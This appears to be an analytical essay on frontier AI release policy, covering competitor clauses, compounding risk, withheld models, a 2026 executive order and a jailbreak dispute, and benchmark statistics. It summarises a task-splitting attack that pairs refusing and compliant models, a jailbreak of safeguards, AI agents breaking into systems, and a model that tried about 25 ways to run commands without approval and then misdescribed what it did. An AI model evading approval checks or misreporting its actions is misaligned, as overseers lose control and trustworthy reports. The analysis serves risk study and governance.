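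Relaxing a model's safeguards to match a rival's can increase total harm even when the rival is already available, as an invented example shows. A hundred people attempt the same crime with the help of AI. Eighty use a famous model whose safeguards stop 95% of them, so four succeed. Twenty use an equally capable but obscure rival that stops only half, so ten succeed, and the total is 14. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, 40 of its 80 users succeed and the total rises to 50. All hundred could have used the rival from the start, but most did not know about it or did not want the trouble of switching.

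If all hundred had already moved to the rival, 50 would have succeeded anyway, and the famous model's stricter safeguards would have prevented nothing. The argument for relaxing them depends on how many criminals switch. A determined group with technical staff would probably find the weakest model. Someone acting alone may use the app already on their phone, and may struggle to set up an open-weight model.

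For the third condition, Williams and colleagues rely on an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. It tested whether someone could get harmful results by dividing a task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that accepts them. The strong model does the difficult but harmless part, so it never produces anything it should have refused, and the weak model does the easy but harmful part.

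The first test was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Jones and colleagues used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, or 300 cases. They asked one of Anthropic's Claude 3 models to write a secure program, then asked a weaker open-weight model to add the flaw. As a check, they also had each model do the whole task alone, both in one request and in steps. GPT-4 judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw.

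In the image test, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a clothed person and Stable Diffusion edited the picture to make the person nude. The researchers judged the images themselves, without knowing which models had made them. The test of hacking scripts used 130 tasks that are hard to divide by hand. For each task, the weak model invented three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the real task.

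The table gives each model's better result when it worked alone.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a hidden flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a hidden flaw | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
| Nude image in an unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |

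The gain varied considerably. Llama 2 70B improved the most on the programming task. A smaller Llama model reached only 4% with Claude 3 Opus, and Mixtral, already at 25.3% alone, rose to 31.3%. In a fourth test, with simulated social media users, the benefit of combining models grew from 5% to 33% when the messages had to turn two people, rather than one, against a politician.

These results count against the assumption that a weaker model adds little risk. A person who had only Claude 3 Opus could not complete the programming task, but adding the much weaker Llama 2 70B raised the success rate to 43%. The baseline matters here too, because someone who already had Mistral 7B could reach 50% without Llama, so Llama would have added nothing on this test.

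The experiments support the third condition only indirectly. Claude and DALL-E kept their safeguards, whereas a competitor clause concerns two capable models that have both relaxed theirs. Jones and colleagues suggested that models with different tools or specialities might also combine in harmful ways, but left this for later work. A defender of the clauses could even cite the results, since a safeguard that criminals can avoid by dividing up a task protects less than its developer supposes. The method is also limited, because Claude 3 Opus, one of the models tested, wrote the programming tasks, and GPT-4 rather than a human expert judged the results. Jones and colleagues also did not try every way of tricking the strong models directly.

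Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved. They advised developers to keep testing a model after its release, because each new model from another developer can be combined with it. Williams and colleagues used the finding a year later when they criticized the clauses. The percentages describe models available in early 2024 and are not a guide to the models of 2026. The general point is more durable because it depends only on one model having an ability that another lacks.

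### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for relaxing safeguards assumes that people who want a dangerous model will find one anyway. That is plausible for some criminals, but not for people who are harmed by accident. They don't look for the chatbot most likely to give bad medical advice or to encourage a suicidal user. They use whichever product they have, so if its developer relaxes the relevant safeguards, more of them are exposed to these risks.

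Suppose a relaxed safeguard leads to serious harm for one user in 100,000. A company with 50 million users would cause 500 cases, and a rival with the same fault and as many users would cause another 500. The rival's cases don't reduce the first company's total. The first company could claim to add no harm only if its users would otherwise have used the rival's product and faced the same danger. Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions around it, because these risks may also grow with the number of risky models deployed.

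Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it, is the weakest case for comparison with rivals. No criminal chooses between the two models. Each model is a separate source of danger, and a company doesn't make its own model less likely to escape by pointing out that someone else's might. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is:

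1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or 1.99%

If each model independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two models carry almost twice the risk of one, and ten carry a risk of about 9.6%. The chances may not be independent, though. If all the models shared a fault that appeared under the same conditions, they might fail together, and the total risk would stay closer to 1%. Williams and colleagues also consider that models might increase the danger from one another. Several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

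A company could therefore reasonably argue for relaxing a filter on questions about well-known weapons, but not for relaxing the controls that stop its own model from escaping. OpenAI's clause partly reflects this by limiting any change to the "capability area" in which the rival has crossed the threshold, but it would not distinguish between harms within one area. In cybersecurity, for example, a criminal may misuse a model, or the model may break into systems on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

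### Small increases that add up

Even if every company made these judgements perfectly, the total risk could still rise. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. One careless company could prompt many others to lower their safeguards at once, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for all. Or each company could accept a small increase in risk without anyone noticing how much the increases add up to.

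The second process is easy to work out. Suppose developers make twenty releases in succession, and each is acceptable because it raises the existing risk by only 5%. If the risk at the start is R, the risk at the end is:

R × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65R

The increases compound because each developer measures its 5% against a level that earlier releases have already raised. The first release adds 5% of the original risk, and the twentieth adds almost 13% of it, although both pass the same test.

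| Release | Increase over the risk just before it | Increase over the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

The middle column uses a moving baseline, the world just before each release, so it never shows an alarming increase. The last column shows the whole increase because its baseline is fixed at the world before the first release. If developers had agreed to stop once the risk was 50% above its original level, they would have refused the ninth release.

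The 5% is an assumption, since no one can yet measure these risks so precisely. Defences may also improve between releases and bring the total back down. But the baseline moves quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A company that can't justify a release by comparison with its rivals today may be able to do so within a year without improving its safeguards.

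So far this erosion is a prediction. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that has used its clause. Anthropic's 2026 policy change weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any existing ones. They worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What the developers can reply

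The best defence of the clauses is that safeguards take money and time, and a company shouldn't have to spend either on ones that protect nobody. Google DeepMind makes a version of this argument when it observes that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The defence works where the three conditions hold, for example when criminals already make regular use of an equally capable open-weight model. It doesn't work for every expensive safeguard. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is a heavy expense, but the monitoring is there to catch OpenAI's own models stealing data or breaking into systems, so it would be just as necessary if no rival did any monitoring.

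Williams and colleagues also point out that safeguards can benefit the company that pays for them by attracting customers and staff, preparing the company for regulation, and protecting its reputation if something goes wrong.

OpenAI can reply that its clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival. This does prevent companies from undercutting each other in turn. If everyone followed the rule, nobody would fall below the first company to drop its standards, but everyone could still fall to just above it. In the example of the hundred criminals, suppose the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards so that they stop 60% of attempts instead of 95%. It is still more protective than the rival, which stops 50%, yet successful crimes rise from 14 to 42. OpenAI's separate condition, that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, would forbid this change, so the clause's effectiveness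 depends on how accurately OpenAI estimates that risk.

Developers can address the problem of accumulation by using a baseline with a fixed date, and some already do. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of a baseline for that comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against that baseline, a model that meets the threshold would still meet it even if rivals had released similar models in 2025.

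A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. It would count all the risk added by the first nineteen developers against the twentieth, and could lead that developer to withhold a model that added almost no risk. The obvious remedy is to report both how much risk the release adds and how far the total has risen. Anthropic's new policy partly does this by requiring a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both overall and marginal risk. The company may therefore have to state publicly that the overall danger is too high while explaining why it is going ahead.

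Public acknowledgement also guards against gradual decline, since outsiders can count the changes and object to them. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment and to share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival. But other companies may take an announcement as a sign that standards are falling and lower their own. An announcement may also hurt the company that makes it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that first recognises a risk and then weakens its protection could find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

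Showing that a rival would have caused the same harm might not protect a company from liability. Williams and colleagues compare the company to a mine owner whose worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. A company that expects such a judgement has a reason to keep its safeguards, but also to say as little as possible if it relaxes them.

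It therefore matters who can refuse a change before the company makes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear at most companies who makes the final decision or can veto it, and warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the industry weaken its standards together. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed. Williams and Freund welcome the greater openness but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

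## Holding back a stronger model while weaker ones are released

A developer can also withhold a model that its own rules would let it release. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks covered by that policy to be low, and it thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. It held Mythos back largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

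### Time for defenders and a trial for safeguards

The skill that lets an attacker break into a program also lets the program's maintainer find and fix the flaw, so it matters who gets the skill first. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets the model on the same day, maintainers have to try to fix all 1,000 before attackers exploit them. If maintainers get it four months early and fix 600, attackers who get it later have 400 left to exploit on any machine that is up to date. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos.

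The head start helps less if people are slow to install the repairs. It also ends as soon as another company releases an equally capable model, so the case for delay is strongest for a developer with a clear lead. Organisations outside the programme benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they can't use the model to check their own software.

Delay also gives the developer time to try out safeguards on a weaker model. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "less broadly capable" than Mythos and said it would test new cybersecurity safeguards on this model first. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills without reducing its other abilities.

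The safeguards sort requests into three groups, as thezvi explains in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. By default, the model refuses uses that are almost never innocent and uses that are sometimes innocent but could do serious harm. It allows common work with less potential for harm. Security professionals can apply for wider access.

Releasing a weaker model this way shows how often the safeguards obstruct honest users and which tricks people try against them. It is a less demanding test of how the safeguards would hold up on Mythos, because serious attackers have little reason to try hard to unlock a model that can't do much for them. The scores that thezvi took from Anthropic's reports show how much the models differed in cybersecurity ability.

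| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (flaws in real software) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Full exploit of the Firefox 147 browser | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

The three models score almost the same on Cybench because the test is too easy to separate them. On the Firefox test, Mythos succeeded 60 times as often as Opus 4.7. Anthropic could therefore defend releasing Opus 4.7 and withholding Mythos, though a reader who saw only the Cybench scores might have wondered why it treated them differently.

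### How Anthropic used Mythos in the decision on Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with Mythos on several risks, and it relies on the comparison more for some risks than for others.

When Anthropic assessed the risk that AI could greatly speed up AI research, it placed Opus 4.7 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos and concluded that the model did not advance the company's "capability frontier". The published scores fit this description. For example, Opus 4.7 made the training of a language model about 41 times faster, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 62 times for Mythos. But Anthropic said it included these scores for comparison and did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on having seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and on its judgement that the model seemed far from able to replace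 the company's researchers, especially senior ones. It did not repeat the staff survey it had run on Mythos, because Opus 4.7 was weaker.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.7 was weaker overall than Mythos and, for similar reasons, remained below the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It also tested the model directly by having nine biology experts try to plan an attack with it. None gave its help the top score. They generally found it less worrying than Mythos because it needed constant steering and gave fewer details that someone could act on.

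The comparison was weakest on the risk that the model itself might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.7 was less able than Mythos to work alone and behaved about as well as Opus 4.6, so it would not raise the risk above the level already assessed for Mythos. But Anthropic had based that assessment on heavy use by its own staff and limited use by certain customers. It acknowledged that public access to Opus 4.7 would create more ways for harm to occur, and added an updated assessment to the system card.

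The comparison with Mythos, the stronger model, was sound for weapons because Anthropic had already considered the effects of releasing Mythos to everyone, but it was incomplete for misaligned behaviour because Anthropic had assessed Mythos only under restricted access. thezvi accepted the general inference that if Mythos did not trigger the policy's limits, a weaker model shouldn't either.

Even so, Opus 4.7 outperformed Mythos on one dangerous task, designing DNA fragments that get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. It was the most reliable of the models Anthropic had tested, although it succeeded for only eight of ten pathogens. Anthropic addressed this kind of risk by keeping strong classifiers on the public model. The model would have needed them regardless of how it compared with Mythos.

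Using a withheld model as the reference also makes a public release look like a smaller step. The strongest Claude model available to the public before 16 April was Opus 4.6, and Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as significantly more capable. The new release gave the public capabilities that Anthropic already had. Anthropic disclosed both comparisons, but only the one with Opus 4.6 measures the change outside the company. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 used the same reasoning to conclude that this model also did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

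### The executive order of June 2026

The announcement of Mythos also led the US government to take a direct interest in release decisions. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

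The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was working on would be covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before its public release.

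The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Even so, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The order contains no penalty for refusing to take part, but they warned that companies that declined might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

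There is good reason to classify the benchmark, since a detailed public test of hacking ability could help people train models to hack. But classification also prevents outsiders from checking the threshold or seeing how close a model came to it. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to publish anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". It added that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

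### The dispute over Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, and well before the benchmark was due, the government forced a released model off the market. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as writing exploits.

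On 12 June the government applied export controls to both versions, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

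The government cited national security, and its concern is easy to understand given how Anthropic had released the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic thought should be limited to vetted partners. Once someone had bypassed those safeguards at all, officials had reason to ask what else the same method might unlock.

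Anthropic replied that the method had not unlocked any special capabilities. It tested less capable models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named as having attempted the exploit could reproduce it, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a marginal-risk argument applied to a way around safeguards rather than to a whole model.

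The argument holds for the reported findings, but those are only what Amazon's researchers happened to obtain. To show that the method could do no more, someone would have to try it on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos can do. Anthropic said the method had exposed no such ability and that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Its post didn't include the prompts it gave the weaker models, the number of attempts or how much direction they received. Those details matter because a tester who already knows where a flaw is can easily give away part of the answer.

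Anthropic also explained that its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably innocent, to create a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past a classifier then reaches only the material in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in its view Amazon's method had reached only the margin.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the method, and says it does so in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also mistakes ordinary coding and debugging for an attack more often. Anthropic did not give a figure for these mistakes, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the classifier mostly stops Fable users from getting help they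 could find elsewhere, perhaps even from Opus 4.8. The benefit to them is that the government let them have Fable back.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and quickly sharing information about serious jailbreaks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that officials had worked with the company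 to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Few of the technical claims in this dispute were independently checked. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI is an outside body, but the Commerce Department had imposed the controls, and the account of CAISI's finding comes from Anthropic, which wanted them lifted. Anthropic's own testing is the source for the claims that weaker models could reproduce the findings and that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but it doesn't report that either repeated the tests. Lutnick confirmed in his statement that the government was satisfied in the end, but he didn't identify which argument satisfied it.

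### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. The score is low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same thing, and high if the jailbreak would significantly speed up even an expert.
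- **Breadth** is how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can learn the technique.

On the first criterion, the Amazon finding would score low if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own recent problem look minor, but the idea is reasonable, and Amazon, whose researchers reported the problem, is helping to write the scale. One weakness of the criterion is that its baseline moves. If a rival releases a model as strong as Mythos without safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had scored high will then score low, even though it lets people do just as much damage. Scores on the other three criteria would not change, so the effect on the overall rating depends on how heavily the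 final version weights each criterion. Anthropic had not proposed weights by the end of June.

The first criterion also requires someone to test what weaker models can do, under comparable conditions and at short notice. Anthropic did this itself during the dispute, but a standard that governments could rely on would need a tester with less at stake.

### Whether the system is still voluntary

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners. In a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to launch the model openly. On 8 July, Axios reported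 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the list of customers. Stratfor, a political risk analysis firm, describes the first users in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's own words show only that the government knew who they were. If officials approved each customer, they were deciding who could use a commercial product, but if they only received a list, OpenAI made the choice, knowing that they might object.

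Critics with different politics came to the same view of these events. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation argued in a post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the nominally voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later made the same argument, reasoning that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request made two weeks after the government had taken its rival's model off the market.

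The legal basis for the action against Anthropic is also in doubt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggested that the export-control rules fitted the case poorly. In May 2025, the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that included a category that would have covered model weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and that the government acted only after customers were using the model.

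The benchmark required by the executive order could address that last objection, because a threshold decided in advance is less arbitrary than a reaction to a single report. But the public still doesn't know what the threshold is. The administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

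The evidence that release now depends on government approval consists of two cases from June and early July, before the framework was due. They show that the government was willing to stop one release and slow another, but not how it has used the benchmark since or whether it has treated companies equally. In his article for the think tank, Conner conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main worry was that officials working in secret could favour some companies or partners over others. He proposed that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

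### What the public loses when a model stays inside

When a company withholds a model from the public, its own staff generally go on using it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. The company had never done such a review before, and did this one because it was worried about the model's abilities. The public got a model of comparable strength, Fable 5, 105 days later, on 9 June. The gap was 127 days if counted to 1 July, when Fable became available again after the shutdown. These figures understate the public's disadvantage, because Fable's safeguards block much of the security work that Anthropic's partners could do with Mythos.

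The gap has since reopened. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company's risk report described a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. Model 2 is therefore a better example of how a company's internal tools can be more capable than its products without any decision to delay than of a company withholding a model out of caution.

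In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. It released that model in September but has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it applies the stricter controls introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The most developed argument against such gaps is in *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog from the summer of 2026. The essay is about AI systems that could seize power, either for purposes of their own or on behalf of a few people. Its argument runs as follows:

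1. A company first uses a new model internally, including to help build the next one.
2. As models take over more of that work, the internal model increasingly shapes the goals of its successor.
3. If the internal model has the wrong goals, or serves only a few people, its successor will probably inherit the fault.
4. By the time the company considers releasing a successor strong enough to seize power, it may be too late. The successor may be able to hide the fault, influence the decision or escape, and competition will push the company to release it anyway.

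Checks that apply only at public release would therefore come at the wrong stage. Delaying release also causes problems. The public and lawmakers see only older models, so they underestimate what is coming. Fewer outside researchers can study the strongest systems or use them to improve safety. A small group inside the company has abilities that nobody else has. The essay recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. A footnote suggests that a company with a model nearly able to automate AI research should release it to the public before using it for that research.

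Some of Anthropic's publications support the essay's claim that internal use carries its own risks. The Opus 4.7 system card describes a case in which an employee asked Mythos Preview to move some code while the classifier that approved its commands was out of service. Over about 70 exchanges, the model tried roughly 25 ways of running commands without approval, including one that could have given it a lasting way around the restriction. When the employee challenged it, the model misdescribed what it had done. Restricting customers' access to Mythos would not have prevented this. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements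 in its models.

The essay is less useful on the short-term risk that led Anthropic to delay Mythos, which was that people would use the model to break into computers within months. It accepts that delay probably reduces this kind of risk in the short term, but considers the effect unclear over one to five years and probably harmful after that, because society would have less practice dealing with powerful models and would face larger jumps when they arrived. It also argues that Mythos posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. Someone mainly worried about cyberattacks disabling hospital computers this year could agree with most of the essay and still want the delay. The essay presents its position as tentative and says its author could easily change it.

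Limited release to partners avoids some of these drawbacks, since it gives outsiders direct experience of the model. The essay argues that it loses most of the benefits of public release. That is probably true of public awareness, which depends on large numbers of people trying a model themselves. The argument is weaker for repairing software, because if the maintainers of a few widely used programs have access, they can protect millions of people who never use the model.

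### Whether delay helps or slows Chinese developers

Opponents of delay often add that it helps China. Stratfor warned that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation in the United States and give Chinese companies the lead in developing and selling rival models abroad. *Beware delaying public deployment*, however, points out that public release may also help followers catch up, because other developers can use a public model in their own research and train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models quickly.

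The two effects are compatible, because one concerns customers and the other concerns technology. Suppose a Chinese company's public models are nine months behind an American company's, and the American company delays its next release by three months. If the Chinese company makes all its progress independently, its next model arrives on time, and customers see the lead shrink to six months. If it relies entirely on learning from the American company's public models, its next model is also three months late, and the lead stays at nine months. In both cases, the American company loses three months of sales, but its technical lead does not shrink as long as it continues development at the same pace.

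The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, and neither Stratfor nor the essay measures how much followers depend on access to the leading models. The answer may also depend on the kind of restriction. A company can release a model but try to block its use for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, according to the essay. The company then keeps most of its customers while giving followers less help. An export control that cuts off every foreign customer protects the technology more, but leaves those customers looking for another supplier.

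## Whether benchmark scores can show that one model is weaker than another

A developer that wants to release a model because it is no stronger than another has to show that it is no stronger. It can almost always show something that sounds similar, which is that the new model is weaker on some measures. Take two equally able models and compare them on ten independent benchmarks, without ties. Each benchmark is as likely to favour one model as the other, so the new model wins all ten with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰. The chance that it trails on at least one is:

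1 − 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%

In practice the figure is lower, because benchmarks overlap and a model that does well on one programming test tends to do well on the next. But even a clearly stronger model usually scores lower on at least one benchmark. If it had an independent 80% chance of winning each of the ten comparisons, it would lose at least one 89% of the time.

### Dominance

A more useful standard is dominance. The reference model dominates the new model if the new model scores no higher on any relevant measure.

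Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compared two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. Sol also averaged 27% on a separate set of attack scenarios, compared with Astra's 59%, and trailed on a third set of smaller tasks. These results support the claim that Sol is no stronger than Astra at hacking, but they don't measure ability in biology.

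When two models are closer in ability, which one scores lower often depends on the benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview a set of expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos later succeeded in 6 of 10. Neither model scored higher on both tests, and ten attempts each are too few to establish which is better at the longer attack.

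Averaging the scores would hide this kind of disagreement. A new model could score 5 points below the reference model on nine tests and 25 points above it on a tenth, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Its average would be 2 points lower than the reference model's, yet anyone planning an attack with a virus would prefer it. In a real case, Claude Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos overall but better at designing DNA fragments that get past screening.

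Whether one model dominates another also depends on which measures count as relevant. Dominance is easy to show on two benchmarks but almost impossible to show on every benchmark ever published. Before seeing any scores, a developer should therefore work out which abilities someone would need to cause the harm and choose tests of those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking domain experts where a model might improve in a narrow, dangerous area while its general scores stay the same.

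Strict dominance on raw scores is too demanding in one respect. If two models were equally able, the new one would score below the old one on every one of ten independent benchmarks only once in 1,024 comparisons, because chance would usually put it ahead on at least one. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this by accepting scores that are equal within a "negligible margin of error". The developer then has to decide how large a margin is negligible and show that any lead the new model has is smaller.

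### Why finding no difference is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally strong, although this is a common inference. A small test will rarely find a significant difference even when a large one exists, so a developer could make almost any two models appear equal by running very few tasks.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published examples of a similar claim, that a compressed copy of a model works as well as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the task-by-task results a reader would need to check the claim. Singh stressed that the claims might still be true.

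Medical researchers use a standard method, the non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. They choose a margin before the trial, then check whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than that margin. A release decision needs the reverse of this test, in which the developer chooses the largest lead it would tolerate in the new model and checks whether the data rule out a bigger one.

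Suppose a developer gives each model 200 tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool. The new model solves 60% and the reference model solves 62%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two scores would vary by chance from one sample of tasks to another, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The new model is 2 points behind. To find the largest lead that is still plausible at the usual one-sided 95% level, add 1.645 standard errors:

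−2 + 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ +6 points

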